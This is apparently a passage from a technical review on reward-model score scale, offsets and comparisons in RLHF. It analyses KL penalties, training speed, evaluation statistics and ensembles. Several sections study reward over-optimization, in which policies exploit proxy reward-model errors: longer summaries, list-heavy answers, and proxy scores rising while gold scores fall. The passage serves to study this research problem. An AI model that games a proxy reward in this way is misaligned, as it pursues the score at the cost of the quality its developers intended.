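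Because a single prompt has too little data, their training method pools all the prompts and fits a network that predicts a relative noise level from a prompt's features. On 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, with a reward model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 65.3% of comparisons against a policy trained by ordinary direct preference optimization. A version with the same noise level for every prompt won 56.6%. The fitted levels seem useful for training, but they may not measure the annotators' noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, without a correction for length, two prompts can get different levels just because their response lengths vary by different amounts.

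### The exchange between scale and β

The size of the scores matters most directly when developers train a policy with a KL penalty. The reason lies in the formula for the optimal policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z, which takes only a few steps to prove. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the quantity to maximize, which is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses from the policy π, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

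β log Z − β × (average of log(π(y) / π*(y))).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The average in the second is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π*.

The offset cancels in this formula, and the reward otherwise enters only as r/β. Multiplying the reward by c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c. The table shows the optimal policies for prompt 1 when the reference policy writes the three responses equally often.

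| Reward | β | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| Model B | 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

If a developer replaces Model A with Model B and keeps β at 1, the policy moves more than three times as far from the reference, even though both models produce the same rankings. Raising β to 3 restores the original policy. A value of β copied from another experiment therefore means little without the scale of the reward model used with it.

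If the scores are in the correct noise units and the reference policy favors neither a nor b, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces a and b in the same ratio as annotators choose them. When a scores one unit higher than b, that ratio is about 2.7 to 1. Setting β to 1/3 cubes the policy's odds to about 20 to 1.

A single β cannot correct scale factors that differ between prompts. In the earlier example, a true gap of 1 became a learned gap of 2 for the sum and 0.5 for the poem. With β = 1, the policy favours the better answer by 7.4 to 1 for the sum but only 1.6 to 1 for the poem. Developers may welcome the weaker preference where annotators disagree, but it comes from label noise, not from a decision about how much each prompt matters.

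With no KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the response with the highest score, whatever the scale. The sizes of the gaps between scores can still affect how long training takes to reach that policy.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Policy gradient methods, the usual training algorithms for RLHF, sample responses from the policy and make those that score above its average more likely. If nearly all the responses the policy is likely to write have similar scores, the gradient is small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with the reward variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The reward variance is the variance in score among the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so offsets don't affect it. For prompt 1 and a policy that writes a, b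 and c equally often, the variance is 0.67 under Model A and 6 under Model B.

Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance of the learned reward to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes it ten times as long. The theorem also shows that the true reward rises slowly when this variance is low. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, shows that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, and the policy quickly learns to write it.

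Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model, which stands in for true preferences. With its labels, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from only pairs of the policy's own responses to only pairs from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores so that the scores were closer together but the responses kept their order.

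Multiplying scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues first normalized all the reward models to one scale. The normalized variances show how widely each model's scores for this particular policy's responses are spread, relative to the model's range.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
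| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training on the gold reward itself raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned models. With longer training, the learned models lost this advantage, because the policy began to exploit their errors and the gold reward levelled off or fell.

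After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in the gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own responses it was −0.28, and for an average of variance and overall accuracy it was 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not be typical. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest increase in the gold reward.

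In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues tried to speed up training by multiplying all the scores by a large number, but this did not change the trends. Training estimates the direction of improvement from a limited sample of responses, and multiplying the scores enlarges the errors in this estimate along with the estimate itself. With a KL penalty, multiplying the scores also has the same effect as using a smaller β.

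### Errors that speed up training

A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that some errors in the reward help training. It studies a simple policy in which each response has its own parameter. That parameter changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Common responses therefore have an advantage over rare ones.

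Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's parameter grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, while the best response's grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. As the policy moves towards the mediocre response, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best response's lead over the average shrinks from 1.44 towards 0.2.

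Shang and colleagues proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1 removes this delay, even though the new score is wrong because that response is much better than the rest. A wrong score usually has little effect if it is below the policy's average reward from the start, or if the policy almost never writes the response.

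In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

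Shang and colleagues used their analysis to adjust pairwise accuracy. The adjusted measure, harm-aware accuracy, does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared both accuracies with the improvement in a gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

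### What a metric loses when it discards scale

Shang and colleagues criticize existing distances between reward functions because they treat all changes that preserve the order of policies as harmless, even though some of these changes slow training. How serious this problem is depends on how much information a metric discards.

A metric that ignores one common factor treats Models A and B as the same for prompt 1. This loses nothing for best-of-n sampling. It loses little for training with a KL penalty if the developer chooses β separately for each reward model, because adjusting β can compensate for the factor. The factor matters to anyone who keeps β fixed or uses the reward gaps to predict how often annotators will agree.

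A metric that uses only rankings also discards the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, and no choice of β can restore them. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give the same ranking as scores of 1, 0.99 and −1, but the second set rewards the best response only slightly more than the next one. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the gold and compressed gold models both have perfect pairwise accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy keeps some of the missing information by comparing scores with the policy's average. It doesn't depend on the offset or the scale, since both change the score and the average in the same way.

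Keeping the scale would not be enough for a metric to predict training speed well, because reward variance also depends on which responses the policy generates. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some initial policies faster than another reward model does, but train other initial policies more slowly. A comparison of two reward functions that ignores the policy therefore cannot predict which will train it faster.

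## Comparing scores from different reward models

Researchers publish summaries of reward scores, such as an average, a percentage gain or a win rate, and rarely the individual scores. Readers then compare summaries from different reward models. To find out which comparisons make sense, one can change a reward model in ways its training data could hardly rule out and see whether the summary changes.

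Three changes to the scores are enough for this test. The first adds a prompt offset C(x), which does not affect the fit. The second multiplies all scores by a positive factor. The third applies an increasing function to all scores, so the responses keep their order but some gaps grow more than others. The last two change the predicted agreement between annotators, but data with one label per pair constrain them only weakly.

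### Seven statistics under three changes

Suppose the old and new versions of a language model answer the same prompts, and one reward model scores all the answers.

| Statistic | Prompt offset | Rescaling | Order-preserving transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Mean gain on the same prompts | Unchanged | Size changes, sign doesn't | Size and sign can change |
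| Percentage gain | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Margin for one pair | Unchanged | Size changes, sign doesn't | Size changes, sign doesn't |
| Gain divided by the pooled standard deviation | Size changes, sign doesn't | Unchanged | Size and sign can change |
| Share of responses above a fixed threshold | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Win rate under one scorer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

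Suppose the old version answers prompts 1 and 2 with b and e, and the new version answers them with a and d. The new version's mean score is 2.5 under Model A, 0.5 under Model A′, and 5.5 under Model B, so a reader can learn almost nothing from that score alone.

The mean gain is 1 under both A and A′, because each prompt's offset appears in both versions' averages and cancels in the difference. The offsets cancel only if both versions answer the same prompts. The gain is 3 under Model B, so the size of the gain depends on the scale.

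An order-preserving transformation can even turn a mean gain into a loss. Suppose the old version scores 0 on two prompts, and the new version scores 3 on one and −2 on the other. The mean gain is 0.5. Halving all positive scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the mean gain to −0.25. Whether the improvement on one prompt outweighs the loss on the other depends on the sizes of the score gaps, which the transformation changes.

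Percentage gains are a worse measure because they depend on the arbitrary offset. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is a gain of 400%. If we add 10 to every score, the same rise is a gain of about 4%. If we instead subtract 0.3, the score rises from −0.2 to 0.2, but the formula gives −200%. Percentages require a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero, and preference data do not provide one. Rescaling the scores leaves the percentage unchanged because it multiplies the gain and the starting score by the same factor.

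A margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels, and applying an increasing function to the scores can't change which response scores higher. But the average of many margins, like the mean gain, can change sign if the function stretches some gaps more than others.

Dividing a gain by a standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale. But if the standard deviation covers responses to all prompts together, it still depends on the offsets, even though they cancel from the gain itself. With equally many responses per prompt, the pooled variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean scores. The average variance within prompts is 0.67 under both A and A′. The prompt means are 0 and 3 under A, which adds 2.25, but 10 and −11 under A′, which adds 110.25. The pooled standard deviations are therefore 1.71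 and 10.53, so the same gain of 1 becomes 0.59 under A and 0.09 under A′. Offsets could happen to bring the prompt means closer together, but large, unrelated ones inflate the pooled deviation. Dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation instead gives 1.22 under A, A′ and B.

A fixed threshold fails all three tests. With a threshold of zero, both of the new version's answers pass under Model A, but d fails under A′ and B. Applying the same transformation to the threshold as to the scores solves the problem for rescaling and for any increasing function, but no single threshold can correct for offsets that differ between prompts.

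The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new version's answer scores higher than the old one's, and it is 100% under all three models. None of the changes in the table affect it, because it depends only on the order of two responses to the same prompt. In the example where halving positive scores reversed the gain, the win rate stays at 50%. Two reward models can give different win rates only if they rank the answers differently on at least one prompt. However, the win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

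### Scores and margins in recent papers

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing models with statistics that don't depend on scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies for social bias. They note that each model defines its own scale, so they use average margins only to describe a single model. To compare models, they use accuracy and a log-odds measure based on how often a model scores one version of a sentence above another. For example, if a model scored the version with a female pronoun higher in 150 of 240 pairs and the other version higher in the remaining 90, the measure would be log(150/90) = 0.51. It is zero when each version scores higher equally often, and none of the three changes affects it.

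Others normalize the scores first, and how they do it matters. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the responses on which reward models disagree most. They had 10 reward models score five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. To allow for different output scales, they subtracted each model's lowest score on the whole dataset and divided by its range. For every two models, they then selected the ten response pairs whose normalized margins differed most between the models, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, which response was better.

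Min-max normalization removes a constant and a scale shared by all of a model's scores, but offsets that vary by prompt can widen the range. Model A's six scores run from −1 to 4, and Model A′'s run from −12 to 11. The margin of a over c is 2 under both models, but after normalization it is 0.40 for A and 0.09 for A′. The normalized margins differ by 0.31 even though the two models make identical predictions about every comparison.

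The selection of pairs depends on scale or offset, but once the pairs are fixed, the final ranking doesn't, because it uses only the reward models' agreement with the judge. The ten agreement rates average 50%, as they would if the two models in each contest always preferred opposite responses. When one model has much smaller normalized margins, the selected pairs are mainly those on which the other model has its largest margins. If larger margins are more often right, this gives the other model an advantage that may come from its narrower range. This effect alone is unlikely to explain the spread in agreement rates, from 24.9% to 91.6%, but it could change the order of models with similar rates.

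Applying the same formula to averages has a different effect. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained language models on mathematics with five reward systems, ranging from a check of the final answer to a learned model that scores each step. They state that the raw rewards are not comparable, and rescale them so that the worst run within each reward system and compute budget gets 0 and the best gets 1. If all runs answer the same prompts, every average contains the same average offset, and subtracting the worst run's average removes it.

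*EmoReward* (2026) applies min-max normalization to the average scores of seven video-generation policies under one scorer, and warns that the results apply only to that set of policies. For example, averages of 1, 1.5 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but adding a fourth policy with an average of −8 changes them to 0.9, 0.95 and 1. A normalized score of 1 means only that a run was the best of its group, so two reward systems can both reach it even when one has produced a much better model. Wilhelm and Kao therefore report answer accuracy as well. A second measure in *EmoReward* uses the coefficient of variation, which depends on the offset because it divides by the mean.

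A plot of score distributions can raise the same problem. *RewardVerse* (2026) maps the outputs of six video reward models to a 1–5 range for display and compares them with human ratings. Two models score mostly near the bottom and two have many scores near the top, and *RewardVerse* concludes that compressed or shifted scales are common. A shift is a real error if the model learned to predict ratings on a fixed scale, but if it learned only from comparisons, the position of its scores between 1 and 5 comes from the mapping and arbitrary offsets.

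Using a single scorer avoids most of these difficulties, but the scorer's units can still matter. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) uses one reward model, ArmoRM, to judge how useful response pairs are for training. It applies the logistic function to the margin between the two responses' rewards, subtracts 0.5, and divides by a measure of how much the responses differ in wording and in probability. Average margins in its main datasets are about 0.01 to 0.04. The logistic function is almost a straight line in that range, so doubling the margin roughly doubles the numerator.

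The numerator of Huang and Goyal's measure levels off as the margin grows, so rescaling the rewards can change which pair ranks higher. Suppose two pairs have margins of 0.02 and 0.04 and denominators of 200 and 300. The second pair gets the higher value. If we multiply the margins by 100, the numerators become 0.38 and 0.48, and the first pair gets the higher value. Huang and Goyal found that their measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in a length-adjusted win rate, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. That result holds for ArmoRM's units, and a developer with a different scorer would have to choose a scale before applying the formula.

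### Proxy and gold scores on one axis

The best-known plots of reward scores show over-optimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising under the reward model used to train it while its true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies, through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and plotted the proxy and gold scores against the policy's distance from the initial policy.

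Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero, so each point on a curve is a mean gain over that policy. Prompt offsets therefore cancel as long as the prompts stay the same. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. The proxies needed a separate correction because the gold model's higher-scoring response was always labelled as preferred, and such noiseless labels do not determine a scale. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxies to fit labels that recorded the gold model's confidence. The proxy and gold curves share a unit if they computed that confidence from gold scores already divided by the standard deviation. Otherwise, the curves may not share a unit.

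In many of the plots, the gold score rises and then falls. This turn doesn't depend on the units of either model. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Multiplying the gold scores by 3 multiplies both α and β by 3, so the peak is three times as high but occurs at the same d. The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), has its peak at exp(α/β − 1), which doesn't change either.

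An order-preserving transformation of the gold scores could move the point where their mean starts to fall. If a few responses become terrible while most improve a little, the mean gold score can fall while the win rate is still rising. The measured turning point may also be wrong if the gold model is inaccurate.

The size of the gap between the two curves is much less informative. Suppose Model A is the gold model and Model B is the proxy. When the policy moves from b and e to a and d, the gold score rises by 1 and the proxy score by 3. The gap grows from 0 to 2, even though B ranks the responses to each prompt exactly as A does and the policy has no error to exploit. Dividing B's scores by 3 removes the gap.

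Gao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. In one experiment, they found almost the same gap for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and took this as evidence that larger policies do not over-optimize more. This comparison depends on the units, even though it uses the same two reward models throughout. Suppose one policy has a proxy gain of 2 and a gold gain of 1, and another has 1.5 and 0.5, so both gaps are 1. If we double the proxy's scores, the gaps become 3 and 2.5. The two gaps stay equal under every rescaling only if the proxy gains are equal. Their other evidence, that both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, is safer because it does not depend on the units.

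Their result about the KL penalty also holds regardless of scale and offset. At a given KL divergence, adding the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. When two runs have equal gold scores, the one with the higher proxy score has the larger gap between proxy and gold in any units.

A gap between proxy and gold scores can also appear when optimization does no harm. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, responses whose proxy score is 2 points above average have a gold score only 1 point above average. Stronger selection widens the gap, but the gold score keeps rising. Here, too, halving the proxy's scores would close the gap.

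*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) states that the gap between a proxy score and an independent measure of quality changes with the proxy's units and offset. The gap therefore needs a declared common scale, and it should not be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration. Subtracting the initial policy's gap removes a constant offset, but the result still depends on the proxy's units. Wahi instead treats a proxy score that rises while the independent measure falls as a sign of over-optimization.

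Wahi gives a small worked example in which a proxy overrates two rare outputs. As n increases in best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10, while the proxy score approaches 1. Multiplying the proxy by 10 would not change the selected outputs or the true-reward curve, but it would increase the final gap between the proxy score and the true reward from 0.9 to 9.9.

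Several recent papers use measures that do not require a common unit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces the two familiar curves, but compares training methods by the highest gold reward each reaches. Offsets and rescaling cannot change the order of the methods when the same gold model scores them all on the same prompts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) plots win rate against KL divergence for proxies with different kinds of error. When the proxy is wrong about the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at first but collapses as the divergence grows.

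*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a policy optimized for the gold reward with one optimized for the proxy, and measures the loss in gold reward. The proxy's scores do not enter this difference directly, but their scale still affects it if the weight of the KL penalty stays the same. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict, before any optimization, how much human ratings will rise as a policy moves a short distance towards higher proxy scores.

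### Combining reward models in an ensemble

An ensemble builds the comparison between reward models into the reward by combining their scores. This is meant to prevent a response that only one model overrates from getting a high combined score, on the assumption that different models make different mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied how much reward models differ when they are trained on the same data. They used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the source. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

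The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The average accuracy for Reddit summaries was 65.8% at the smallest size and 71.4% at the largest. The standard deviation among the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points across all tasks and sizes.

Differences between the reward models became clearer under optimization. Out of 64 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models gave the same one the highest score 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The top-scoring summary averaged 2.88 on the model used to select it, but only 2.35 on models with a different pretraining seed. The comparison is fair even though these averages come from different reward models, because every model is used for both selection and evaluation, so its offsets and scale affect both averages. The models' rankings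 of the policy's responses also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining the scores of several reward models by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Some of these are meaningless when each model's offset is arbitrary. Suppose three reward models score two responses, y and z, to the same prompt, and we then add 10 to the first model's scores and subtract 10 from the third's.

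| | y | z | y, with offsets | z, with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third model | 1 | −1 | −9 | −11 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | −1 | −9 | −11 |

Response y still has the higher mean, because the offsets add the same amount to both responses' means (here, zero). But z now has the higher median, because the second model has the middle offset and its score becomes the median for both responses. The minimum is now the third model's score, so the other two models no longer affect it. Subtracting the standard deviation also fails, because differences in offset look like disagreement about the response.

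Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy is to penalize the sum of the two scores in each training pair. They add the term

η (r(x, y1) + r(x, y2))²

with η = 0.01. (They print it with a plus sign in an objective that they maximize, but it has the intended effect only as a cost.) For a single pair, the penalty is lowest when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero, and reaching that point requires no change in the gap between them. For the three pairs from prompt 1, the average penalty is 0.007 under Model A and 4.0 under Model A′. Both have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.25, so training would strongly favour A.

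The penalty gives the models a shared zero for each training prompt, at about the average score of the compared responses. On a new prompt, the zero depends on how each network generalizes. The penalty doesn't equalize the models' scales either, so a model with large units can still dominate the mean. *DARC* (2026) deals with both problems by standardizing each scorer's scores within each prompt. It subtracts the scorer's average over all the candidate responses and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. For prompt 1, Models A and B would both give 1, 0 and −1. Standardizing requires scoring all the candidates first, and it gives trivial differences on one prompt the same spread as large differences on another.

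With the penalty in place, the method of combining scores made little difference. When the largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat the unoptimized policy in 88.3% to 90.0% of comparisons, and the mean did best. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining seed reached 87.3% with the mean, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons.

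The same judge's scores showed over-optimization during reinforcement learning. With a single small reward model for the assistant task, the average score fell from 1.43 to 1.03 and then to −0.35 as Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025. With the mean of an ensemble of five differently pretrained reward models, the score rose from 1.51 to 1.75 and then fell to 1.22, so the ensemble delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The judge's offset and units can't explain the difference, because the same judge scored all these policies. Its errors could explain the difference, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Win rates from a separate language model acting as judge showed more over-optimization, falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

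All members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained a list. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's responses did. In the Reddit summarization task, training doubled the length of the summaries. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so neither a shared zero nor a cautious way of combining scores could have revealed the errors.

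## Comparing one model's scores across prompts

Using a single reward model removes the differences between scorers but not those between prompts. Suppose a developer keeps the three highest-scoring of the six responses in the running example. Under Model A these are d, e and f, which are all the responses to prompt 2. Under Model B they are a, b and c, which are all the responses to prompt 1. The two models rank the responses to each prompt identically, yet the filtered datasets have no responses in common.

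Using a single quality threshold for all prompts has the same problem, and so does ranking prompts by difficulty. A developer might treat a low average score as a sign that a prompt is hard. Under Model A, the averages are 0 for prompt 1 and 3 for prompt 2, so prompt 1 looks harder. Under Model B, they are 10 and −5, so prompt 2 looks harder.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list what happens to common uses of the scores when every response to a prompt gains the same constant:

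| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Comparing two responses to one prompt | None |
| Best-of-n sampling | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts with one scorer | None |
| Ranking policies by mean score on identical prompts | Cancels |
| Keeping the top fraction of responses across prompts | Changes which responses remain |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | Changes how many pass and how good they are |

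A ranking of policies is reliable only if all of them are scored on the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran 20 trials in which they randomly gave five policies different mixes of prompts. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by mean score differed from the ranking on all prompts in 0 to 12 of the trials.

### How much scores vary between prompts

Although the offset is arbitrary, it might still be small in practice. To find out, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. For the six responses in the running example, this share is 2.25 / 2.92 = 0.77 under Model A and 0.99 under A′.

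The audit covers seven reward models. Four learned from preference pairs: two Skywork models and the Tulu 3 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, and a smaller Skywork model. The other three, ArmoRM, URM and DPA, learned to predict ratings of individual responses, which determine an offset, unlike preference pairs. The table gives results on the HelpSteer2 validation set.

| Reward model | Share between prompts | Share under one generic prompt | Drop under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations | Responses scoring highest under their own prompt |
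|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 3.16 | 99% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 3.60 | 98% |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 88% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 3.65 | 99% |
| URM, 8B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 3.25 | 99% |
| DPA, 7B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 3.37 | 94% |
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2.77 | 99% |

For human ratings of the same responses, the estimated share is −0.01, effectively zero (the estimate corrects for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero). So a third to two thirds of the variation in the models' scores has no counterpart in the ratings. This comparison may overstate the difference, because annotators rated the responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt in sequence and could have graded them against each other. In the older HelpSteer set, where a separate annotator rated each response, the human share is 0.26, or between 0.32 and 0.55 after corrections for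 noise in the ratings. Eighteen scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65 on that set.

The last three columns come from controls in which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed the prompt and left the response alone. When they paired each response with four other prompts chosen at random, its score usually fell by several standard deviations, so the scores depend on whether a response fits its prompt. Rewording the prompt moved scores by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

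Scoring one response under two prompts is also a comparison across prompts, so an offset shifts the difference between the scores by C(x) − C(x′). These shifts should roughly cancel over many random swaps, which makes the average drop more trustworthy than the result of any single swap. Expressing that average in standard deviations is less reliable, because large offsets inflate the standard deviation.

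When the generic prompt "Please respond." replaces every prompt, all responses share one offset, but the scores still cluster by original prompt about as strongly as before. This clustering must come from the responses, since answers to the same question have similar topics, lengths and styles. However, it no longer follows quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic one. Strong clustering by prompt therefore doesn't show whether the scores contain useful information about the prompts.

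### Raw scores against centred scores

A more direct test is to remove the prompt-level part of the scores and see whether selection gets better or worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write reference responses to each prompt, twelve in the first two tests below and six in the third. For each prompt, they subtracted the references' average score from each candidate's score. This centring doesn't change the order of the candidates for a given prompt. They then kept the top 30% of all candidates, once by raw score and once by centred score, and compared the quality of the two selections using labels produced without the reward models.

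The HelpSteer labels are human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 for four responses to each of 378 prompts. A second test used summaries of 500 news articles and labelled each summary with the share of key facts it included. The third used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions. The figures are the centred selection's average minus the raw selection's, so a negative number means centring made the selection worse.

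| Reward model | Helpfulness (0 to 4) | Facts included (0 to 1) | Instructions obeyed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM, 8B | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA, 7B | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero everywhere except for Tulu 3 and ArmoRM on the summaries. The −0.333 is a loss of a third of a rating point, not a difference between reward scores. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. Selecting by raw Skywork V2 scores raised this to 3.27, but selecting by centred scores raised it to only 2.94, so centring eliminated three quarters of the benefit of filtering. Centring replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and the ones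 it added averaged 2.65, which accounts for the loss: 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Centring removes both the arbitrary offset and any real difference in how well the prompts were answered. It made the selection worse, so on these data the real differences outweighed the noise from the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the reference average to subtract on the other half, and the chosen fraction was zero in eleven of twelve cases.

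They also tried predictors that used only one part of the score. A predictor based on prompt-level information alone, which cannot distinguish a prompt's good responses from its bad ones, selected responses with average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. For both large Skywork models, it beat a predictor based on the centred score alone, by 0.12 and 0.20 points. These models learned from preference pairs, so their training loss did not depend on the prompt level.

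The size of the loss depends on the references, which were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer responses. With six references from a third language model, the loss shrank to 0.256 for Skywork V2 and to 0.022 for DPA, which is indistinguishable from zero.

It is also debatable whether a developer should filter training data by raw score. A filter can raise its pass rate by favouring easy prompts, and a training set full of easy prompts may teach a model little. On IFEval, all six candidates passed the check for 218 prompts, and all six failed for 54. On HelpSteer2, 21% to 27% of the responses kept by raw score had a lower rating than the other response to the same prompt. Centring each score on the other response's score reduced this to between 10% and 18%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on preference data filtered each way, but the policies barely differed from the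 starting model or from each other, so the experiment could not settle which filter produces better training data.

### Unidentified is not the same as uninformative

A quantity that doesn't affect the loss can still carry information, because the network applies the same parameters to every prompt. Training on comparisons for one prompt therefore affects the network's scores on all the others.

Suppose a reward model has only two features to work with, the number of errors in the response and the length of the prompt in hundreds of words:

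r = −2 × errors + v × length.

Suppose a reward model scores a response as −2 times its number of errors plus v times the length of its prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the length term cancels, and the data determine the weight of −2 but not v. For example, a short prompt (length 1) might have responses with 0, 1 and 2 errors, and a long one (length 10) might have responses with 3, 4 and 5. With v = 0, the scores are 0, −2 and −4 for the short prompt and −6, −8 and −10 for the long one. This ranks all six responses correctly by number of errors, although no annotator compared responses to different prompts. With v = 1, the model fits the data equally well, but the scores become 1, −1 and −3 for the short prompt and 4, 2 and 0 for the long one, so a response with three errors scores higher than a response with none.

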